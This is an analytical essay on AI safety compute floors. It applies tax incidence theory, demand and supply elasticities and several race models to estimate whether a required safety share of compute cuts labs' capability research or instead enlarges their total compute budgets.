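# Whether AI safety floors cut capability spending or raise total compute budgets

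## What a safety floor is and why the size of the budget matters

A safety floor is a rule that requires an AI developer to use at least a set share of its computing power, or compute, for safety work. Compute is time on specialised chips, which a company can count in chip-hours. The best-known proposals set the minimum at a quarter or a third.

A developer that has to do more safety work could get more compute for it instead of taking compute from the work of building stronger models. The floor would then cost the developer money but might slow its progress little or not at all. Most people discussing these floors assume that the developer's compute is fixed, so every chip-hour spent on safety is lost to building stronger models, but that may be wrong. Whether a floor slows AI development or mainly makes it more expensive depends on how much of the compute for safety is new and how much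 is taken from other work.

### What labs use compute for

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's use of its chips into three categories. *Customer compute* runs finished models for paying outside users. *Capability compute* makes the models stronger. It includes the large training runs, the experiments researchers use to plan them, and the internal inference (running trained models) that supports both. Labs do a lot of internal inference because AI agents now carry out much of their research. *Safety compute* goes to research and testing meant to make models less likely to cause harm. Capability and safety compute together make up the lab's *research budget*.

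Gan's baseline puts 50 percent of compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a different illustration: 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for other research, 19 percent for customers, and most of the rest for idle chips and for the classifiers that screen traffic for misuse. Neither split is measured, but Gan also cites the 2026 accounts of a frontier lab that spent no more than 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers, which is closer to Dean and Larsen's 19 percent than to Gan's 45 percent.

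The line between capability and safety work is blurry, since a technique that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, regardless of its effect on safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way. They want a definition that holds up when companies relabel their projects, and they would rather misclassify some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. Such strict definitions reduce the share of a lab's current compute that counts as safety work, so the lab has further to go to reach any given floor.

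### The proposals and what they are shares of

The call for a minimum share predates the current debate. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in *Science* by 25 researchers, asked for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets. Gillian Hadfield, one of the 25, spelled out the request in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*: it applied to major technology companies and to public funders, and the money was to go to "safety and ethical use". So the base was an R&D budget in money, which includes salaries, and the purpose was wider than safety research. A lab could in principle meet the target by hiring people and leave its chips where they were. (A year earlier OpenAI had made a pledge in compute, of 20 percent of what it had secured by then.)

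More recent proposals set the floor as a share of compute. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. Within about a week, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded with a list of options on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI. One option sets a minimum share of compute for customers, for example 70 percent, and another for "transparent" safety work, for example 25 percent. Transparent means the lab publishes all code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors can then check whether the lab published the work, which is easier than judging whether an experiment was really about safety. A lab also has little reason to do its most valuable capability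 research in public.

The customer minimum in that plan is a share of all the lab's compute. If the safety minimum is too, the two together leave 5 percent for capability research. This is far more restrictive than a 25 percent safety floor alone, and most of the restriction comes from the customer minimum.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks for something milder. Labs would commit to giving safety 25 percent of compute by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability, and to giving it more as models improve further. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stands at 169. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where by ptd's reading safety often takes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. Behind the 205 is a comparison of damage. The post puts the cost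 of Chernobyl at $700 billion and that of the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion, and it assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Closing the gap takes seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points on top of 169, which lands around 205. ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified, and also that 25 percent is too little for models that strong. The argument for it is that companies might actually agree to it.

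The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, sets no compute share.

Someone would have to check that companies follow any of these rules. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among different uses, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are physical and expensive, and companies already keep track of them, so they are easier to verify than an input like good ideas.

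### How much labs spend on safety now

A floor, σ, changes a lab's behaviour only if it is higher than s0, the share the lab would choose without it. Such a floor is *binding*. A 5 percent floor would have no effect on a lab that already gives safety 6 percent.

The best public evidence on s0 is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D over one week, 13 to 20 July, went to safety. The R&D total excludes customer compute.

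Anthropic called the estimate conservative. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, the company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the figure leaves out the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers. It also reports the company's caveat that compute share is a poor guide to total effort because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training.

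Sources disagree about what a companion figure of 12 percent measures. KSL and IT之家 give it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. All three agree on the 6 percent figure, which would be the starting point for a floor on research compute.

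The 6 percent figure covers only one week at one company. A week with a big training run under way could look quite different from a week without one, and Anthropic may well differ from its competitors. The safety share could also rise without any rule as models become more dangerous. That matters for a proposal like ptd's that takes effect only later, because its effect depends on the gap between 25 percent and what labs would otherwise be spending by then. Even so, 6 percent is a reasonable starting point, and it happens to match Dean and Larsen's illustration, where non-capability research gets 4 of the 68 points that go to research.

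### A lab with 100 units

Suppose a lab has a research budget of 100 units of compute. It spends 6 on safety, the same share as Anthropic in July, and 94 on capability research. A regulator then sets a safety floor of 25 percent of the research budget.

If the budget stays at 100, safety must get 25, which leaves 75 for capability research. Capability research therefore loses 19 of its 94 units, or about 20 percent.

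Now suppose the lab keeps all 94 units of its capability compute and adds safety compute until it complies. Those 94 units may make up at most 75 percent of the new budget, so the budget has to grow to 94 / 0.75 = 125.3 units, of which 31.3 go to safety. Capability research carries on as before, and the lab pays for about 25 extra units. The lab could also choose a smaller increase and give up some capability compute. If it raised its budget to 110 units, for instance, it would satisfy the floor with 27.5 units of safety compute and 82.5 of capability compute.

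| | No floor | Floor, fixed budget | Floor, partial absorption | Floor, full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 100 | 100 | 110 | 125.3 |
| Safety compute | 6 | 25 | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| Capability compute | 94 | 75 | 82.5 | 94 |
| Change in capability compute | – | −20% | −12% | 0% |

Safety research gets the most compute when labs fully absorb the floor, because a quarter of a larger budget is a larger amount. People could campaign for the same floor while expecting opposite effects from it. Those who want more safety research without slowing AI down should therefore hope that labs absorb the floor, while those who want to slow AI down should hope that labs can't.

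These figures change moderately with the assumptions. If a more generous count put the lab's starting safety share at 10 percent instead of 6, capability compute would fall by about 17 percent under a fixed budget. With a floor of one third, which is closer to what Bengio and colleagues asked for, it would fall by 29 percent, and full absorption would require a total budget of 141 units.

Lab budgets are growing fast, so a "fixed" budget here means one that grows or shrinks just as it would have without the floor. If a lab was on course to double its research budget from 100 to 200 units over a year, then under a floor and a fixed budget it would end the year with 150 units of capability compute, up from 94 at the start. Without the floor it would have had 188, so the loss is again 20 percent. A floor can therefore slow capability research even while capability compute rises every month.

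### Why the budget might not be fixed

Gan's model makes the fixed-budget assumption explicit. The lab in the model has a committed stock of compute that grows over time, but no policy changes how fast it grows, so extra safety compute has to come from capability research or from customers. Gan can cite a company filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded the available capacity. The assumption is hard to dispute over a few weeks, when a lab has only the chips already in the data centres.

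Over a year or two, it is much less obvious that a lab's compute budget is fixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers, and that the best-funded frontier developers combined probably used less than half. A lab with money might be able to bid for the rest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. None of this proves that a lab would spend more because of a safety floor, since a lab that can raise another ten billion dollars may already have plans for it.

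### Who is billed and who pays

Taxes raise a version of this problem. The law names who must send in the money, but that person can often pass the cost on to someone else. Tax incidence is the economic study of who ends up paying. Suppose a city charges landlords $100 a month for every flat they let. If tenants have nowhere else to live, rents rise by close to $100 and the tenants pay. If tenants can easily move to the next town, a landlord who raises the rent gets an empty flat, so the landlord pays. In between, they split it. The split depends on how easily each side can go elsewhere, and much less on who is billed.

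The cost of a safety floor falls first on the lab's research budget, and capability research may shrink as a result. But investors bear the cost if they fund extra chips, and customers bear it if the lab moves chips away from them or raises their prices. Even companies that no floor applies to could bear part of it if labs outbid them for scarce chips.

The *capability burden* measures how far the floor reduces capability compute. It equals 1 when capability compute drops as far as it would under a fixed budget, from 94 to 75 units in the example, and 0 when the lab raises its budget enough to keep all 94 units. The lab that raises its budget to 110 units has a burden of roughly 0.6.

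## A floor works like a tax paid in compute

Under a 25 percent floor, a lab must buy one unit of safety compute for every three units of capability compute. This makes capability compute more expensive, and the capability burden depends on how the lab and the chip market respond to the higher cost. The derivation below is an original calculation that applies the standard theory of tax incidence to a floor, except that the proceeds of this tax go straight back into buying chips.

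### What a unit of capability compute costs

Let p be the price of a unit of compute, K the lab's capability compute and C its research budget, both in units of compute. If safety gets exactly the minimum share σ, capability research gets the rest:

K = (1 − σ) × C, so C = K / (1 − σ)

Each unit of capability compute therefore requires 1/(1 − σ) units of total compute and costs p/(1 − σ). Without the floor, the lab would devote a share s0 of its compute to safety, and the same unit would cost p/(1 − s0). For the lab with 100 units and an initial safety share of 6 percent, a 25 percent floor raises the cost from 1.064p to 1.333p, an increase of 25.3 percent. The lab had to expand its budget by the same percentage to keep all 94 units of capability compute.

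The size of this tax is easy to misread because a floor is a fraction of total compute, not of capability compute. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002) point out in *Tax Incidence*, a survey of the theory, that an income tax of 33 percent and a sales tax of 50 percent take the same share of real resources, because the first is a fraction of the total and the second a fraction of what remains. Similarly, a floor of 25 percent is equivalent to a 33 percent surcharge on capability compute, a floor of one third to a 50 percent surcharge, and a floor of one half to a 100 percent surcharge. Raising the floor in equal steps therefore raises the surcharge by a larger amount each time.

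Banks have long faced a rule of this form. A central bank may require them to keep a fraction τ of their deposits as reserves that earn no interest, which leaves 1 − τ of each unit deposited to lend. *On the Use of Reserve Requirements in Dealing with Capital Flow Problems* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 1999) treats the requirement as a tax. If competing banks must pay an interest rate i to attract deposits, they must charge borrowers i/(1 − τ) to break even. This is the cost formula above, with deposits in place of chips and loans in place of capability compute. As with a floor, the requirement changes a bank's behaviour only if it exceeds the reserves the bank would hold anyway.

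If depositors can earn i elsewhere, they won't accept less, so borrowers pay the tax. If borrowers can borrow at i elsewhere, banks can't charge them more, so depositors pay it and earn only (1 − τ)i. The economist Eugene Fama noticed in 1985 that large certificates of deposit in the United States, which were subject to reserve requirements, usually paid the same rate as exempt commercial paper, so those depositors evidently weren't paying the tax.

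The cost formula assumes that the lab's own safety work scales with its capability research, as it would if most of that work were testing new models before release. If the lab would instead do its 6 units of safety work regardless of how much capability research it did, an extra unit of capability compute would cost it only p before the floor, and the floor would raise that cost by a third instead of a quarter. The numbers below use the first assumption.

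Phasing in a floor delays its full burden. Lifland and colleagues would start their transparent safety minimum at about 5 percent and raise it to about 25 percent once it seemed to be producing safety progress without much capability progress. A lab that already gives 6 percent of its compute to safety would not have to give more at first, provided it was willing to publish most of that work. They would also let a lab donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits, but each donated unit would reduce the compute left for its other work as much as a unit it used for safety itself.

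### If chips cost the same as before

Suppose first that the lab can buy any amount of compute at the price p. How much capability compute it gives up then depends on its *demand elasticity*, ε, the percentage by which it cuts capability compute when the cost rises by one percent. If ε stays the same over the whole rise in cost, the lab ends up with

K = K0 × ((1 − σ) / (1 − s0))^ε

where K0 is the 94 units it started with. Dividing the result by 0.75 gives the research budget.

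| Demand elasticity ε | Capability compute | Safety compute | Research budget | Change in capability compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 31.3 | 125.3 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 112.0 | −11% |
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 100 | −20% |
| 2 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 79.8 | −36% |

A lab with ε = 0 buys its 94 units of capability compute whatever they cost. At ε = 1, the outcome is the same as under a fixed budget. Each unit costs 1.253 times as much and the lab buys fewer units by the same factor, so its total spending doesn't change. Above 1, the lab cuts capability compute so much that its total budget shrinks, though safety still gets 19.9 units, up from 6. This would happen if the lab had other uses for the money that were nearly as good as capability compute, such as hiring researchers or buying data, so that a 25 percent rise in cost was enough to make it switch.

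Published models differ on whether the lab chooses how much compute to buy. Gan's model takes the lab's compute as given. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) assumes that each lab buys as much compute as it likes at a price per unit and splits it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of all labs' total performance, and the winner gets a prize of fixed value unless there is a disaster.

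A simplified version of that race suggests that labs free to choose their own budgets would not raise them to absorb a floor. It leaves out disasters and has two identical labs whose performance grows with the square root of compute. When the labs are level, one percent more compute raises a lab's chance of winning by an eighth of a percentage point. Each lab therefore buys compute until one percent more would cost an eighth of one percent of the prize. Its total spending on compute is then an eighth of the prize, whatever the price of compute. If a floor makes capability compute 25.3 percent more expensive for both labs, they spend the same amount as before and get less capability compute. This is ε = 1, the same result as with a fixed budget, even though the model doesn't limit what the labs may spend.

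This version is too simple to use for estimating ε for a real lab. A prize that grew with the winner's capability would change the answer, and adding disasters back in might too. But it shows that a fierce race doesn't guarantee absorption, because each lab cares about being ahead of the other, and if the floor slows both equally, neither falls behind.

### When the lab gets something for its money

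Treating the extra safety compute as a pure cost to the lab, as this section has so far, is probably too pessimistic. Research on employment law shows why. Between 1975 and 1979, 23 US states passed laws requiring health insurance plans to treat childbirth like comparable illnesses, and a 1978 federal law did the same nationally. In *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*, Gruber (1994) estimated that adding this cover cost roughly 1 to 5 percent of wages, depending on the worker. He found that the wages of the affected groups fell by about the full cost, while the amount they worked hardly changed. He treats such mandates as "benefit taxes". To the extent that workers value the cover, they accept lower pay for it, and the employer has little reason to hire fewer of them.

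Under a floor, the lab may value the safety compute it has to buy. It chose to give safety 6 percent, so at that point one more unit of safety compute was worth about as much to it as one more unit of capability compute. The first units the floor adds should therefore have little net cost to the lab, and only later ones should be worth almost nothing to it. If their value to the lab falls steadily from the full price at 6 percent to nothing at 25 percent, the extra safety compute is worth half its price on average. The net cost of capability compute then rises by 12.7 percent instead of 25.3. With chips at a constant price and ε = 0.5, the lab would keep 88.6 units of capability compute instead of 84.0, and its research budget would grow to 118 units.

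A lab may value more safety work even if it isn't already doing it. It might want to put 15 percent of its research compute into safety, for example, but hold back because its rivals won't. A floor that binds all of them removes that reason, and the extra safety compute may then be worth more to each lab than its earlier choice implied. Gruber asks a similar question about maternity cover, namely why employers wouldn't already offer it if workers valued it fully. He suggests adverse selection, where the plans with the best cover attract the most expensive members.

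Safety work may also advance capabilities. When Lifland and colleagues modelled their proposal, they assumed that spending 25 percent of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research. At that rate, a fifth of safety compute is in effect capability compute. Under a fixed budget of 100 units, effective capability compute would fall from 95.2 to 80, or by 16 percent instead of 20. Under a transparency rule, competitors would share these advances, so the advances would offset the loss to the frontier as a whole more than they would help any one lab.

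### When the price of chips moves

The frontier labs together use a large part of the world's compute, so they can't take its price as given the way a single small lab can. If a floor leads them to try to buy more chips, they will bid the price up, and the higher price will make each of them cut back further than the table above implies.

How much the price moves depends on the *supply elasticity*, η, the percentage increase in the compute available to labs when its price rises by one percent. This increase includes both new chips and existing chips that other users give up.

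It is simplest to work in natural logarithms, written ln, with Δ for "change in". For small changes a change in the logarithm is close to a percentage change, and unlike percentages, logarithms add up exactly. Write the floor's effect on the cost of capability compute, at an unchanged price of chips, as

t = ln((1 − s0) / (1 − σ))

which in the example is ln 1.253, or 0.226. Three relations then settle the outcome.

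- Labs cut capability compute in response to the whole rise in its cost, from the floor and from the price of chips: Δln K = −ε × (Δln p + t)
- Complying with the floor means holding more compute in total for each unit of capability compute: Δln C = Δln K + t
- Suppliers provide more compute only at a higher price: Δln C = η × Δln p

Putting the first and third into the second gives the change in the price of chips:

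Δln p = t × (1 − ε) / (ε + η)

and from that the changes in the research budget and in capability compute:

Δln C = t × η(1 − ε) / (ε + η)

Δln K = −t × ε(1 + η) / (ε + η)

Under a fixed budget C doesn't change, and the compliance relation gives Δln K = −t. The capability burden, φ, is the actual fall in ln K divided by that fixed-budget fall:

**φ = ε(1 + η) / (ε + η)**

Fullerton and Metcalf use the same logarithmic method and warn that it is an approximation suited to small tax changes, though some economists have applied it to large ones. Here the formulas are exact for a floor of any size as long as ε and η stay constant as the floor raises costs. They might not, since a lab might barely react to the first 10 percent of extra cost and react sharply to the next 15.

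Suppose ε = 0.5 and η = 1. The price of compute rises by 7.8 percent, the labs' research budgets grow from 100 units to 107.8, and capability compute falls from 94 units to 80.9. The burden is two thirds. If the price had stayed constant, the burden would have been one half, and capability compute would have fallen to 84.0 units.

| Capability burden φ | η = 0 (no extra chips) | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η infinite (constant price) |
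|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| ε = 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| ε = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ε = 2 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2 |

With η = 0 the formula reduces to ε/ε, which is 1 however strongly labs respond to price. The supply of chips is fixed and a quarter of the research compute must go to safety, so capability research gets the rest. The price of compute rises until labs make the required 20 percent cut to capability research. With ε = 0.25, it would have to nearly double. If labs value the extra safety compute, the price rises more, but capability research still ends up with 75 units.

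As η grows without limit, φ approaches ε, as in the constant-price case. When ε = 1, φ is 1 for every η, because labs want exactly as many chips as before and the price doesn't change. The formula is undefined only when ε and η are both zero. Labs would then refuse to give up any capability compute, but no more chips could be had at any price, so no price would balance supply and demand.

In the ε = 0.25 row, the burden is 1 with no extra chips, drops to one half at η = 0.5, and then falls only slowly. Labs that are reluctant to cut capability compute bid the price up a long way, and a large price rise brings in a fair number of extra chips even when supply is not very responsive. So if labs are reluctant to cut, whether supply responds at all matters much more than how strongly it responds.

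The pattern reverses below the ε = 1 row. Labs with ε = 2 demand fewer chips in total once the floor applies, so the price falls, which reduces the cut in capability compute. The more responsive the supply, the less the price falls and the larger the cut.

The right η depends on which labs the floor covers. If it covered a single lab, that lab's extra purchases would hardly affect the world price, so it would face something close to the last column. If it covered all frontier labs, their combined purchases would raise the price and move them towards the left of the table, where the floor is harder to absorb.

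Any rise in the price of compute also affects labs that the rule doesn't cover, which could help or harm safety. Jensen and colleagues find that when competing labs are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if safety gets harder fast enough as performance improves. In that case, labs with cheap compute would improve performance faster than their safety work could keep up, and a higher price slows them down. If safety doesn't get much harder, a higher price mostly leads labs to buy less safety.

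### Why an ordinary compute tax would cut less

If the floor were an ordinary tax, the first column of the table would look different. Fullerton and Metcalf analyse a wage tax that employers pay. If workers supply the same amount of labour whatever they earn, their wage falls by the full amount of the tax, and the cost to employers doesn't change. In the same way, if governments taxed compute at 25.3 percent and the number of chips couldn't change, chip owners would receive about 20 percent less. Labs would pay the same as before and do as much capability research. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, lists a drawback of a sales tax on data-centre compute: AI developers would bear it only indirectly, through higher prices from data-centre operators. With a fixed stock of chips, those prices wouldn't rise, so developers wouldn't bear the tax at all.

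A floor on the same fixed stock takes 19 of the lab's 94 units. It differs from a tax in where the proceeds go. Fullerton and Metcalf stress that a tax's effects depend on what the government does with the revenue, and that simple analyses often ignore this. Economists commonly neutralise the problem by assuming that the government spends the money as consumers would have. A floor is about as far from neutral as possible, because all its "revenue" goes on the good it makes more expensive.

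Splitting the formula in two shows how much this matters:

φ = εη / (ε + η) + ε / (ε + η)

The first term is the burden of an ordinary tax that raises the cost of capability compute by the same factor and whose revenue is spent outside the chip market. The second is the effect of spending that revenue on chips instead. With ε = 0.5 and η = 1, each term is one third, so the tax alone would leave 87.2 units of capability compute and the floor leaves 80.9. If chip supply is fixed, the first term is zero and the second is 1. If supply responds without limit, the second term is zero, and a floor cuts capability compute exactly as much as the tax would.

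Some proposals combine features of a tax and a floor. Gan mentions that Charles Jones, in a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, asks on the last page whether a tax on GPUs, the main type of AI chip, should fund safety research. If such a tax added 33 percent to the price of capability compute and the revenue went to renting chips for safety research, it would have the same effect on the chip market as a 25 percent floor. If the revenue went to researchers' salaries instead, chips would stay available for capability research, and the burden would be closer to the first term alone.

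The bank rule resembles a floor more closely than the sales tax does, because reserves come out of the same deposits as loans. If banks that held no reserves must start keeping 25 percent of their deposits in reserve, and they can't attract more deposits, their lending falls by 25 percent regardless of how much people want to borrow.

### Labs that are short of money

This analysis assumes that a lab can pay for the compute it wants. A capital-constrained lab would buy more compute at today's price if it could raise the money. It already spends all it has, so its spending doesn't depend on how much it values another chip, and it continues to spend all it has under a floor. If the price of compute stays the same, the outcome is the fixed-budget one and the burden is 1, whatever the lab's ε would be without the capital constraint.

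If every lab is in this position, the elasticity of chip supply doesn't matter either. The labs spend the same amount on chips as before, so neither the price nor the number of chips they get will change.

The burden is heavier for a constrained lab that competes with richer ones. Suppose its rivals cover part of the floor with extra spending, which raises the price of compute by 5 percent. The constrained lab's budget now buys 95.2 units instead of 100, which leaves 71.4 for capability research, and its burden rises to about 1.2. A floor that applies equally to all labs can therefore widen the lead of the richest ones.

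A capital-abundant lab, which can finance all the compute it wants at today's price, follows the burden formula. It absorbs part of the floor if ε is below 1 and some extra supply is available. But having the funds to absorb the floor doesn't give the lab a reason to do so. With ε = 1, a lab with unlimited funds ends up with the same 75 units as one that can't borrow. With ε = 2 and a constant chip price, the lab with unlimited funds drops to 59.8 units, while the constrained lab keeps 75.

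The 25 percent rise in cost also makes capability compute less attractive to the constrained lab, but the lab cuts back less because it had wanted more compute than it could afford. Suppose it has money for 100 units but would have bought 150. With ε = 2, the floor lowers the total it wants by 20 percent, to about 120. That is still more than it can afford, so it goes on buying 100. If it had wanted only 110 units, the floor would have lowered that to about 88, which is within its budget. The lab would then buy only 88 units, with 66 for capability research.

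A floor can also turn an abundant lab into a constrained one. A lab that can just afford the 100 units it wants has no unmet demand today. With ε = 0.5 and a constant price, it wants 112 units under the floor, and unless it can raise another 12 percent, it ends up with the fixed-budget result. The outcome for labs with ε below 1 therefore depends on whether they can pay for the larger budget they would want under the floor. If ε is above 1, better access to capital can't reduce the burden and may well increase it.

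## How far labs would cut capability compute when it costs more

Nobody has measured ε for research compute, although it determines whether a floor makes a lab's research budget grow or shrink. But economic theory links each reason for buying compute to a value of ε, and labs' circumstances give some idea of which reasons apply to them.

A lab buys capability compute until the last unit is worth just what it costs. When the cost rises, the lab cuts back until the last unit it keeps is worth the new cost. If giving up 1 percent of its capability compute makes the last unit m percent more valuable, ε is 1/m. The figures below are for the lab with 94 units of capability compute under a 25 percent floor, with the price of chips held constant.

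### A lab that weighs compute against its cost

Take a lab with no close rival that earns V × K^a from K units of capability compute, where V is a constant and a lies between 0 and 1. Each unit costs c, including the safety compute that has to go with it. The lab's profit is V × K^a − c × K. It is highest when the last unit earns its cost, aV × K^(a − 1) = c, which gives

K = (aV / c)^(1/(1 − a))

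ε is then 1/(1 − a), which is always above 1, so the lab's research budget falls. With a = 0.5, four times the compute earns twice the money and ε is 2. The lab cuts capability compute to 59.8 units and its research budget to 79.8. With a = 0.1, ε is only 1.11, and the lab cuts capability compute to 73.1 units and its budget to 97.5. A large technology company that could put its money into many other businesses may behave somewhat like this.

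But the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the payoff. Earnings might instead approach a ceiling, for example V × (1 − k/K), where k is another constant. Each 1 percent cut would then make the last unit about 2 percent more valuable, so ε would be 0.5 and the research budget would rise to 112 units.

The market for AI models gives hints of both shapes. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They found that each extra point on an index of model intelligence was associated with a price about 4 percent higher, so the most capable models sold at a large premium. But in December 2025, 90 percent of the tokens (the units of text used to measure and bill usage) came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the best available model scored above 0.7.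 That looks like a ceiling on how much capability many existing uses need, although better models may also attract customers who had no use for the old ones.

The value of ε also depends on whether a lab can replace compute with researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two: the percentage by which labs reduce their ratio of compute to labour when compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to labour. The estimate depends on how compute is measured. It is 2.58 for total research compute, so labs replace compute easily. When the measure is instead the number of experiments near the size of frontier models, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labs can hardly replace those experiments with researchers.

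Suppose compute makes up 70 percent of a lab's research costs and the lab wants to keep its research output constant. By a standard result on the demand for inputs, its ε equals the other 30 percent times the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.77 on the first estimate and about zero on the second. The second seems closer to a frontier lab's position today, because AI agents running on the lab's own chips do much of the research. Replacing experiments with more agent time would therefore exchange one kind of capability compute for another.

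### A race for a fixed prize

The simplified two-lab race earlier gave an ε of 1, and the same result holds for any number of identical labs. Suppose n of them compete for a prize worth V, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' capability compute. A lab that buys K units while its rivals together buy R gains V × K/(K + R) and pays c × K. At its best choice, V × R/(K + R)² = c. Since the labs are identical, R is (n − 1) × K, and each lab's spending comes to

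c × K = (n − 1)V / n²

Each lab's spending does not depend on c, the unit cost of compute. Three labs racing for a $450 billion prize would each spend $100 billion at any unit cost. If a unit costs $1 billion, each lab has a research budget of 100 units. Under a safety floor that covers all three, each still buys 100 units, and 75 of them go to capability research.

Each lab has a reason to cut capability compute when it costs more, but that reason weakens as its rivals cut too. Once all three labs have cut by 20 percent, one more unit of capability compute raises a lab's chance of winning by 25 percent more than it did before, which exactly offsets the higher cost.

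A prize that grows with the winner's capability doesn't make labs more willing to absorb the floor's cost. If the prize is worth V × K^a to the winner, the same calculation gives an ε of 1/(1 − a), as for the lab without rivals. Competition may also make companies more sensitive to costs in general. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI developers' energy use, a dominant developer expands despite relying on carbon-intensive power, while competing developers respond more to energy costs.

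This race resembles the contest for commercial leadership between labs of similar strength, where a small lead helps but doesn't settle the outcome. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a contest between three labs. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. Gan chose the strength of this effect to make the model reproduce labs putting half of their compute into capability research, rather than measuring how much a lead is worth.

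A floor can also make labs want more capability compute. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety raises capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, leaving none for customers. More safety research makes fast progress less dangerous, so labs have less reason to hold back. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 percent. The size of the shift depends heavily on the assumption that labs lose nothing by taking compute from customers. But any lab that holds back partly for fear of catastrophe would have less reason to do so under a floor that reduced the risk.

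Other models hold the total fixed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. They find that having more companies shifts "a fixed industry resource pool" towards speed. If a floor moved part of such a pool to safety, speed would lose the same amount, so the capability burden would be 1 by assumption. They also find that AGI always arrives sooner when each company has more resources, but companies in the model don't raise those resources in response to a safety rule.

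### A lab that has to keep up

A lab's ε is close to zero if it would lose a great deal by falling short of a certain level of capability compute. It still buys its 94 units at the higher cost, so its research budget rises to 125.3 units. The clearest example is a lab that is under a floor when its rival isn't. If the rival has 94 units and the lab must keep up, it needs 94 too.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer" that has a rival a year behind it and believes that letting the rival catch up would be disastrous. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds an equilibrium in which a company that has fallen behind always develops at full speed until it catches up. Development has no direct cost in their model, so the result is about the risk of disaster and the rival's lead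 and can't show how much a lab would pay to keep up.

OpenRouter data suggest that falling behind can be expensive. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model usually kept the top position for only a few months in 2025. The ten most-used models in December had held 20 percent of the market four months earlier. But OpenRouter customers can switch models more easily than most. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, more than half of the companies used only one model in any given month, and most of those that used several still did over 90 percent of their work on one.

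Even a lab that has to stay ahead may be able to cut some capability compute. In Gan's race model, cutting capability research from 50 to 25 percent of compute lengthens the last stretch of AI development from 18 months to 22. A lab with a year's lead could accept the four-month delay and remain ahead of a rival that didn't slow down. Its ε would be near zero only once it had used up the lead it was willing to lose.

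A company that races because it fears a rival may still care about the cost of compute. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that companies might race for AGI even when they expect it to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. This is why danger doesn't make them leave the race. But when compute is expensive, a company can avoid the cost by buying less.

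### A floor on one lab or on all of them

If a safety floor covers every lab, they can all cut capability compute by 20 percent without any of them falling behind the others. A lab would need another reason to raise its total budget instead, such as competition from a foreign lab outside the rule or customers who insist on a certain level of capability.

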